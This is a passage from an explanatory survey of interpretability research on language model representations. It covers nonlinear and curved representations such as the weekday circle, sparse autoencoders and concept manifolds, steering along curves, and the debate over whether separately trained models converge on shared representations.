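Csordás and colleagues found a clearer departure from linearity in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary in a single vector. They trained the networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues explain that the direction of each contribution to this vector identifies the symbol, and its order of magnitude identifies the symbol's position in the sequence.

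For example, suppose that the first symbol has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The network would store the sequence A, B, A as

A + 0.1B + 0.01A = 1.01A + 0.1B

The contributions still sum, and each symbol has its own direction, but distance along the A direction now encodes the positions at which A occurs rather than how strongly A is present.

A linear probe also can't tell whether the third symbol is A. The possible values along the A direction, in increasing order, are 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.11. The answer alternates between no and yes across these values, so no single threshold separates them. A nonlinear procedure can find the largest contribution, subtract it and repeat. Because this resembles peeling an onion, Csordás and colleagues call such representations "onion" representations.

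This refutes both linear reading and scaling, at least for these networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, since the networks were small and the task artificial. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though they count circles as linear. But Lee and colleagues list other curved representations in language models, including spirals for numbers and for the periodic table.

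### Relations that are rare in the training data

A model can also represent a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear map leads from the subject to the object:

h_object ≈ Wh_subject + b

Here h_subject comes from a middle layer and h_object from the last one. The same W and b must work for every pair, turning "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo". In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, such maps tended to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training data. The researchers found none for relations with rare pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

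Failure to find a map counts against the claim that the model can get from one concept to another by a linear step. It does not refute any of the four claims in the table, because a linear probe might still read a company's industry or its chief executive's name from the activation. Earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues suggests that the failures don't occur because the models hadn't learned the relations, since they had learned both kinds well. Frequency may be the cause, but so far the evidence is only a correlation.

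### Who chased whom

If a sentence's representation is the sum of its words' vectors, it loses word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this problem by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role.

They use a scheme from cognitive science called the tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector r. The tensor product f⊗r is a table that contains every coordinate of f multiplied by every coordinate of r. The representation of the whole sentence is

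h = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). With the verb and the outer transformation left out, the two sentences become

| Sentence | Cats as subject | Cats as object | Dogs as subject | Dogs as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

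The model can recover the subject linearly, by multiplying the table by the subject's role vector. The recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20b, and found that it approximated them closely. When they replaced a model's representations with the formula's output, the model's behaviour changed little. When they edited the structure to change the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

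These results count against the claim that a word makes the same contribution wherever it appears. They leave most of the linear picture intact, because the products add up and a linear operation can separate them. Treating "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as separate features would also preserve addition, but a model with 1,000 words and 10 roles would then have to learn 10,000 unrelated vectors instead of 1,010. Unrelated vectors also would not explain why McCoy and colleagues' formula worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject. The fit does not prove that models multiply in exactly this way, since other schemes can also bind words to roles.

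### Any network, any algorithm

These examples suggest that researchers should also look for nonlinear representations, but an unrestricted search causes a serious problem. Distributed alignment search swaps part of one activation for the corresponding part of another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) generalised the search with a map φ that gives each activation new coordinates. They apply φ to both activations, swap some coordinates, and map back with the inverse of φ. If φ is a rotation, this is the ordinary linear search.

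They proved that if φ can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof makes further assumptions, most of them mild. Every input must produce a different activation, each possible output must have an activation that leads to it, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm. Since each activation then identifies its input, φ can act as an enormous lookup table. It can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and return an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though φ is performing the computation.

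The problem also arises in practice. In one task, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, the swaps produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even when the models had random, untrained weights and couldn't do the task.

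Rotations gave a more believable result. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress at the task. This might suggest that the model represents the variable linearly, a view Sutter and colleagues lean towards but admit they cannot justify formally. Their dilemma is that linear maps can miss nonlinear representations, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm in a network that doesn't use it.

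### What could replace linearity

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think it leaves out what makes an explanation good. Some map from the network to the algorithm may always exist, and it may let researchers control the network, but a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. Suppose an algorithm decides whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by checking whether the pictures in each pair match. If a network works this way, the explanation should still predict its answers when arrows replace the pictures, which a lookup table built from the old pictures couldn't do.

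Sutter and colleagues' own results support this test. When they trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. Their nonlinear maps did work on new sentences that used familiar names, so ordinary held-out examples are not enough. The new inputs have to differ in ways that should not matter if the explanation is correct. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on inputs that differed in this way, such as questions about prices with the currency changed.

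Researchers could also penalise complicated maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler nonlinear maps became sufficient for a perfect match, so the complexity a map needs might indicate how directly the network represents a variable. But researchers had the same debate about probes and never agreed on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex probe. Untrained networks can still serve as a control. If researchers can use a map to find the algorithm as easily in an untrained network as in a trained one, the match is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

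Requiring a map to be linear doesn't by itself rule out false features either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that the diagonal swap described earlier, which joins an unused direction to one that controls the output, also occurs in real models. They trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English speakers said "the man is" but "the woman are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. It succeeded in Pythia 1B, although there is no reason to expect the model to contain such a rule. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers proved that they can also create false features under stricter conditions.

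The second example is a feature that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use an internal variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but such swaps worked with the slightly more flexible map.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then examined the two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb. When the researchers removed both carry coordinates from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore doesn't seem to need them, although other parts may have compensated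 for the loss. It may still represent the carry nonlinearly, and finding it would then take a more flexible map and stricter checks.

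## How each unit describes a concept laid out on a curve

Neurons, probes, sparse codes and steering vectors each give a different picture of the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). A simplified version with two coordinates is enough to compare them. Put the seven days at equal angles around a circle of radius 1:

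| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

### Four descriptions of one circle

Suppose the two coordinates are neurons. The first is 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it measures closeness to Monday but can't distinguish the day before from the day after.

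A linear probe picks out a day such as Monday by projecting onto that day's position, (1, 0), and checking whether the result is above 0.8, since the next-highest score is 0.62. The same probe would work if the model stored the days along seven perpendicular directions, in which case Monday would score 1 and every other day 0. The probe is right every time in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the days lie on a circle or along seven separate directions. The probe's scores on the other six days would show the difference, but researchers usually report only the accuracy.

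In a sparse code with non-negative strengths, the dictionary depends on how many entries may be active at once. If only one may be active, the dictionary needs seven entries, one pointing at each day. A researcher inspecting them would find seven clean features, "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and might never suspect that the days lie on a circle. If two may be active, three entries are enough. The red, green and blue directions from the colour example would work, since Tuesday is 1.07 times red plus 0.90 times green. Red is then active on five of the seven days, and green and blue on four each, so no entry corresponds to a single day. A penalty on total strength favours the seven entries, because the strengths for Tuesday total 1 with its own entry and 1.97 with red and green.

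Steering from Monday to Thursday usually means adding more and more of the difference between them, which traces a straight line. The line's midpoint, (0.05, 0.22), is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. If later layers score each day by projection, the scores at the midpoint run from −0.22 to 0.20, compared with −0.90 to 1 for a day on the circle, so they barely separate the days. The arc from Monday to Thursday stays at a distance of 1 from the centre and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The steering vector also fails from other starting points. Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but gives (−1.28, 1.22), which lies outside the circle and is closest to Thursday.

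### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues generalise this example to other shapes. They suppose that an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface):

h = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

For example, m₁ might be a point on the weekday circle and m₂ a point on a curve for temperature. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula becomes the familiar sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a model to reason with and do not claim that it holds in real networks.

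An SAE could represent a manifold in three ways:

| Regime | What the latents do | Weekday version |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group covers the whole manifold, and the latents' strengths give the position | Close to the code with three entries |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own region, and the latents are rarely active together | The code with seven entries |
| Dilution | Many latents with overlapping regions cover the manifold, and no small group is enough | Perhaps 20 latents, several of them active on each day |

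Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. Their definition of capture allows no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. The weekday example needs three latents because their strengths can't be negative, so the definition may be slightly too strict.

They also prove that an idealised decoder achieves capture if a suitable group of latents exists, the reconstruction is accurate and the latents are close enough to perpendicular. For a circle, the cosine between any two latents must be below 1/3. The directions of neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary with one latent per day.

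One experiment tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The space had 128 dimensions, and four manifolds were active at a time. The SAEs were TopK models with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active. Each manifold was scored by how well a group of latents no larger than its number of dimensions could rebuild it. The score peaked at about four active latents and fell on either side. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents covered every point. Even at the peak, the SAEs can't capture the manifolds completely, because four manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can't include the whole group for each.

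Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colour, temperature, age, year and weekday. For each concept, they chose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained kept rising even after they had chosen many more latents than the number of dimensions the concept occupies, so they concluded that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Individual latents still had recognisable ranges. Some year latents followed the final digit, so they peaked every ten years, while others followed the decade. For weekdays, different latents were strongest near different days, much like the seven entries in the example.

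If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers need a way to find the group. Similarity of direction is a poor guide, since Monday's direction has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each pattern as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

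Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After allowing for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A large value of either sign suggests that the two latents belong to the same manifold. Negative values count because the latents in a shattered circle exclude one another.

In a small comparison with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the groups cleanly, but cosine similarity did not. On a full SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, whose latents track imprecision and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make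 the groups less distinct.

Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has developed dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions, and it applies sparsity to whole blocks. It reports that every version it tried recovers concept manifolds.

### Does curvature explain the failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents and why steering with a single latent is unreliable.

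A smooth circle has no natural boundaries between latents' regions. If we rotated seven evenly spaced latents by 20 degrees, they would cover the circle just as well, so two SAEs could learn different sets. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents of different SAEs had poorly matched directions, yet the SAEs' codes for points on the same manifold were arranged in very similar ways. This is weak evidence that the lack of natural boundaries causes the mismatch. Any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the manifold's shape, as they point out, so the codes should agree whatever makes the latents differ.

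Curvature is probably not the only reason SAE latents change between seeds. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, every feature was a straight direction, and most SAEs still recovered few of them. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents often respond to punctuation and fragments of words, which are not obvious examples of curved concepts. A direct test would compare how often latents that belong to curved concepts and all other latents reappear under a new seed. If both groups reappeared equally often, curvature would not explain the instability.

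For example, adding Thursday's direction to Monday at strength 1 gives a point only 0.45 from the centre, because the Monday part is still there. Bhalla and colleagues did not test this argument about steering, because they steered between the average activations for different values of a concept rather than with single latents. The argument would be weaker if single latents steered straight concepts just as badly as curved ones.

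### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller picture of how a model uses a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In the main example, a line holds up to 50 characters and already contains 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line. Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to work them out.

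Gurnee and colleagues began with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these tracked the number of characters so far in the line. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. About two were active at a time.

They then averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features rebuild this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A linear probe also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

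To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve. If each were just a number along a line, an attention head's dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing as the count rose. With a curve, the head can first rotate one of the quantities. In a simplified version with two circles, the score is

cos(θ_count + δ − θ_width)

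where the two θs are the positions on the circles and δ is the rotation. The score peaks when the count is a fixed amount below the width, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that work roughly like this, each with a different offset. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together they can.

The model then represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

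Interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that encodes the count with the average for a different count. Changing six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break.

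Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same computation. Described with features, a single rotation becomes many separate connections, a complication they call a "complexity tax". But they found the curve only because they had learned from the features what to look for. Their earlier attempts with probes failed, partly because they did not know to distinguish the line width from the character count.

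Describing a concept as a curve requires a quantity that researchers can measure, so they relied entirely on features for the choice of the next word. Averaging over many lines also hides detail. For example, three features that are active at about 20–45 characters differ in the line widths they respond to, but a curve averaged over all widths can't show this.

The study also gives evidence against Bhalla and colleagues' explanation of instability. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, although this comparison did not isolate the effect of the seed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, fixes where the ranges begin. Latents on a circle might still be less stable, because a circle has no starting point.

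T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes a similar experiment on open models. Some SAE latents again rose and fell with position in the line, but their automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering can follow the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or the straight line between two days.

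Along the curve, the model's preferred answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention, adding up the distance along each path:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
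| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would make the answer probabilities change in a natural order. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The match was weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

A straight path and a path along the curve have the same endpoints, so the straight path is enough to turn Monday into Thursday. The curve is useful for reaching intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues steered a model whose predictions followed a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, aiming to move the mean to 500 without changing the spread. Steering in a straight line made the predictions much more spread out by the time the mean reached 500, while steering along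 the curve kept the distribution's original shape.

Fitting the curve normally requires labelled examples for each value of the concept. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning distances between activations from differences in the model's output. The method reached the intended answer on all four of the paper's arithmetic tasks, and its paths were more natural than those of the alternatives when there were few possible answers.

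### A ring or seven spokes?

A smooth curve through the seven days of the week doesn't prove that the model uses the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Steering near the output, at layer 28, changed the model's predictions smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Steering at layer 2 barely changed the predictions near each day but changed them rapidly between days. Later layers therefore seem to treat a range of positions as the same day.

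Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the space between days represents anything. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day, suggesting that the circle might encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

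When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. The activations did move towards the centre as the sentence became less definite. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mostly moved all seven days together and did not rotate them around the circle.

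These results suggest that weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven latents, one for each day, may describe the model's use of weekdays better than a continuous ring does, and the strength of each latent might indicate how certain the day is. This is an inference from the geometry, not a result about SAEs. The sensitivity test is less conclusive than the others because the model's scores for the names of the days account for much of the step-like pattern. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

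### Parameter components and written descriptions

A rank-one subcomponent receives only one number from an activation, the dot product v·h. If v is (1, 0), Tuesday and Sunday both give 0.62, so one subcomponent can't convey a day's position on the circle. Moving every day forward by one is a rotation of the plane, which also needs at least two subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover known multidimensional mechanisms in small artificial models, so needing several subcomponents is not an obstacle in principle. But researchers would have to recognise that the subcomponents belong together.

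VPD's masks might prevent it from splitting such a rotation into a separate piece for each day. A piece contributes nothing on Monday only if v is perpendicular to Monday's direction. No vector in the plane is perpendicular to more than one of the seven days, so every piece would contribute on at least six of them. The argument does not apply to a matrix that feeds a nonlinearity, because a neuron with a threshold can stay inactive on every day but one. These are inferences from how the method works, and a real model's decomposition might look different. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD's components are uninterpretable and edit poorly in models larger than the four-layer one, which makes the question hard to settle in a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

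An activation verbaliser can name a day without revealing how the days are arranged, since "the text mentions Tuesday" is consistent with the days lying on a circle or having seven separate directions. It can also describe intermediate values, such as "about 40 characters into the line", but it may omit them, as Chalnev's verbaliser did with two-digit products.

To test whether a verbaliser's descriptions follow the circle of weekdays, researchers could give it the midpoint between the activations for Monday and Thursday. If the days have separate directions, an accurate description should mention both days. If they lie on a circle, it should mention Tuesday or Wednesday, or no particular day.

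## Whether separately trained models share the same units

Engels and colleagues found weekdays arranged in a circle in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two models trained by different companies. A unit that appears in only one model may be an accident of that training run or a product of the method that found it, but both explanations become less likely when the same unit appears in several models. Researchers could also label a recurring unit once and reuse the label in other models.

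Researchers can look in one model for a counterpart to a particular neuron, direction or latent in another, or they can compare the two models' activations as a whole, without dividing them into units. Most of the recent debate has been about the second approach.

### Comparing two sets of activations

Similarity measures compare how two models arrange the same set of inputs. Comparing the models coordinate by coordinate makes little sense, because their activations may have different numbers of coordinates, and the fifth coordinate in one model has no special relation to the fifth in the other.

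For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a researcher runs the inputs through both models, subtracts each model's average activation, and takes the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table of similarities for each model, K and L. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. A score of 1 means the tables are proportional. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations does not change the score.

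Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only the closest inputs. For each input i, let N_A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in the first model and N_B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the second:

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The measures can disagree. Suppose two models each place six words along a single line:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
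| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because one model places animals in the middle and the other places vehicles there.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models, which were given images from Wikipedia, with language models, which were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more each caption's nearest neighbours in its representation matched the corresponding image's nearest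 neighbours in the vision models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that fewer representations suit a network that must solve many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. It also shows that, in an idealised case, networks trained to recognise which observations occur together end up with the same table of similarities, whether the observations are images or text. The proof requires images and text to be lossless records of the same events, which real captions are not. More detailed captions did raise the agreement between language and vision models.

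The agreement was still modest. The highest mKNN between language and vision models was about 0.16, with k = 10 and 1,024 image–caption pairs. On average, an image and its caption therefore shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Random pairing would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

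### The dispute over calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can seem more similar because of their width and depth, independent of what they have learned. CKA between unrelated activations is above zero, and it grows with the number of dimensions (width) relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to score highly by chance.

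To correct for both, they shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched images, and recalculated the highest score across layers each time. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below τ counts as 0. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between neighbours, only on which inputs were neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on a global arrangement.

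Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove the trend in CKA. The CKA expected by chance depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary. When researchers calibrate the maximum over layers, τ reflects the layers with the highest chance level, even if the highest score comes from a different layer. For example, suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and τ is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model's best score is 0.50, but another of its layers raises τ to 0.30, so its calibrated score is 0.29 and it looks less similar than the small model.

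They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its similarity to vision models:

| Model family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, the one family in which raw scores grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. This result is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, but it is not evidence that convergence occurs. Two of the families had only three model sizes each.

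The evidence from neighbours also depends on how similarity is measured. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and mKNN rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, both trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. The number of inputs also affects the score. With k fixed at 10, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, because a larger set contains closer neighbours and makes the test more demanding. This fall doesn't mean that the agreement disappeared, since the score was about twice the chance level in the small set and 14 times in the large one.

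*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The paper connects all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. This overlap grew with model ability even after calibration, but agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. However, every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so most of the apparently global agreement is about nearest neighbours.

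### Untrained models and shared attributes

Similarity between trained models is weak evidence of shared learning if untrained models are just as similar. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between the same architectures with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

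These are raw scores, and the chance level of CKA may differ between trained and untrained models. This matters less for neighbour overlap, whose chance level depends only on k and the number of inputs. Untrained transformers probably agree because they all mix the same words in similar ways, much as a random network preserves enough of the text for an SAE to find interpretable latents. A high score therefore needs an untrained control before it counts as evidence of convergence. Trained models may still share some of what they have learned, since training could replace one kind of similarity with another.

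Usama and Chang also found that models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Similarity is therefore not a reliable sign that models have converged on the truth.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of what models might share. They write a model's representation of an input X as

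h(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input X has, such as "animal" or "red", and it is the same for every model. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. M, A and the noise differ between models. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on that model's strengths and directions. This would explain why neighbours are more consistent across models than distances are.

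Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 30 sets of representations from text, image and multimodal models. They compared pairs of models using mKNN, which measures how much two models agree on which inputs are most similar. The sparse codes usually had a higher mKNN than the activations they came from, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Most exceptions were pairs of models that processed the same kind of input. Subtracting each model's average activation also increased agreement in every pair, so some of the agreement hidden in raw activations can be uncovered without an SAE. Bangachev and colleagues had also removed SAE latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs, which may have had a similar effect.

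### What identical outputs reveal

We can work out mathematically how similar two models must be if they behave identically. A token's raw score, or logit, is h·u, where h is the final activation and u is the token's output vector. For example, if h is (2, 1) and u is (3, 4), the logit is 10. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the first coordinate of every output vector, h becomes (4, 1) and u becomes (1.5, 4), but the logit is still 10.

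The same trick works with any invertible matrix A:

(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = h·u

A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The two versions of the model assign the same probability to every token, but the coordinates of their last layers differ, and the angles and distances between activations may differ too. Testing a model's behaviour therefore cannot show which coordinates of its last layer are the real ones.

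Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is also the *only* freedom, given certain conditions. If two models always produce the same probabilities, they agree on the log ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens, so

(u₁ − u₂)·h = (u₁′ − u₂′)·h′

where the primes mark the second model. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If h has M coordinates, M suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for h′, and the solution is h′ = Ah for a single invertible matrix A that works for every input.

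The main condition is diversity, meaning that the differences between output vectors must span the whole space. If the space has M dimensions, this requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations of a few thousand dimensions easily has enough. The two models' last layers must also have the same number of dimensions, though the rest of their architectures can differ.

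Identical outputs would guarantee a lot about linear units in the last layer. If a probe w reads a concept from one model, the probe A⁻ᵀw reads it equally well from the other. A sum of feature directions also keeps its form:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … becomes Ah = f₁(Ad₁) + f₂(Ad₂) + …

The strengths f₁ and f₂ are unchanged, but two features with perpendicular directions in one model may have nearly parallel directions in the other. The task therefore doesn't determine the angles between features.

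Training can determine a model's internal representation even when its outputs do not. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear autoencoders and counted how many pairs had nearly the same representation. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs did at any finite amount of data. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the pairs agree reliably once there was enough data. Real networks are more complicated, and some of the paper's predictions failed on small image classifiers.

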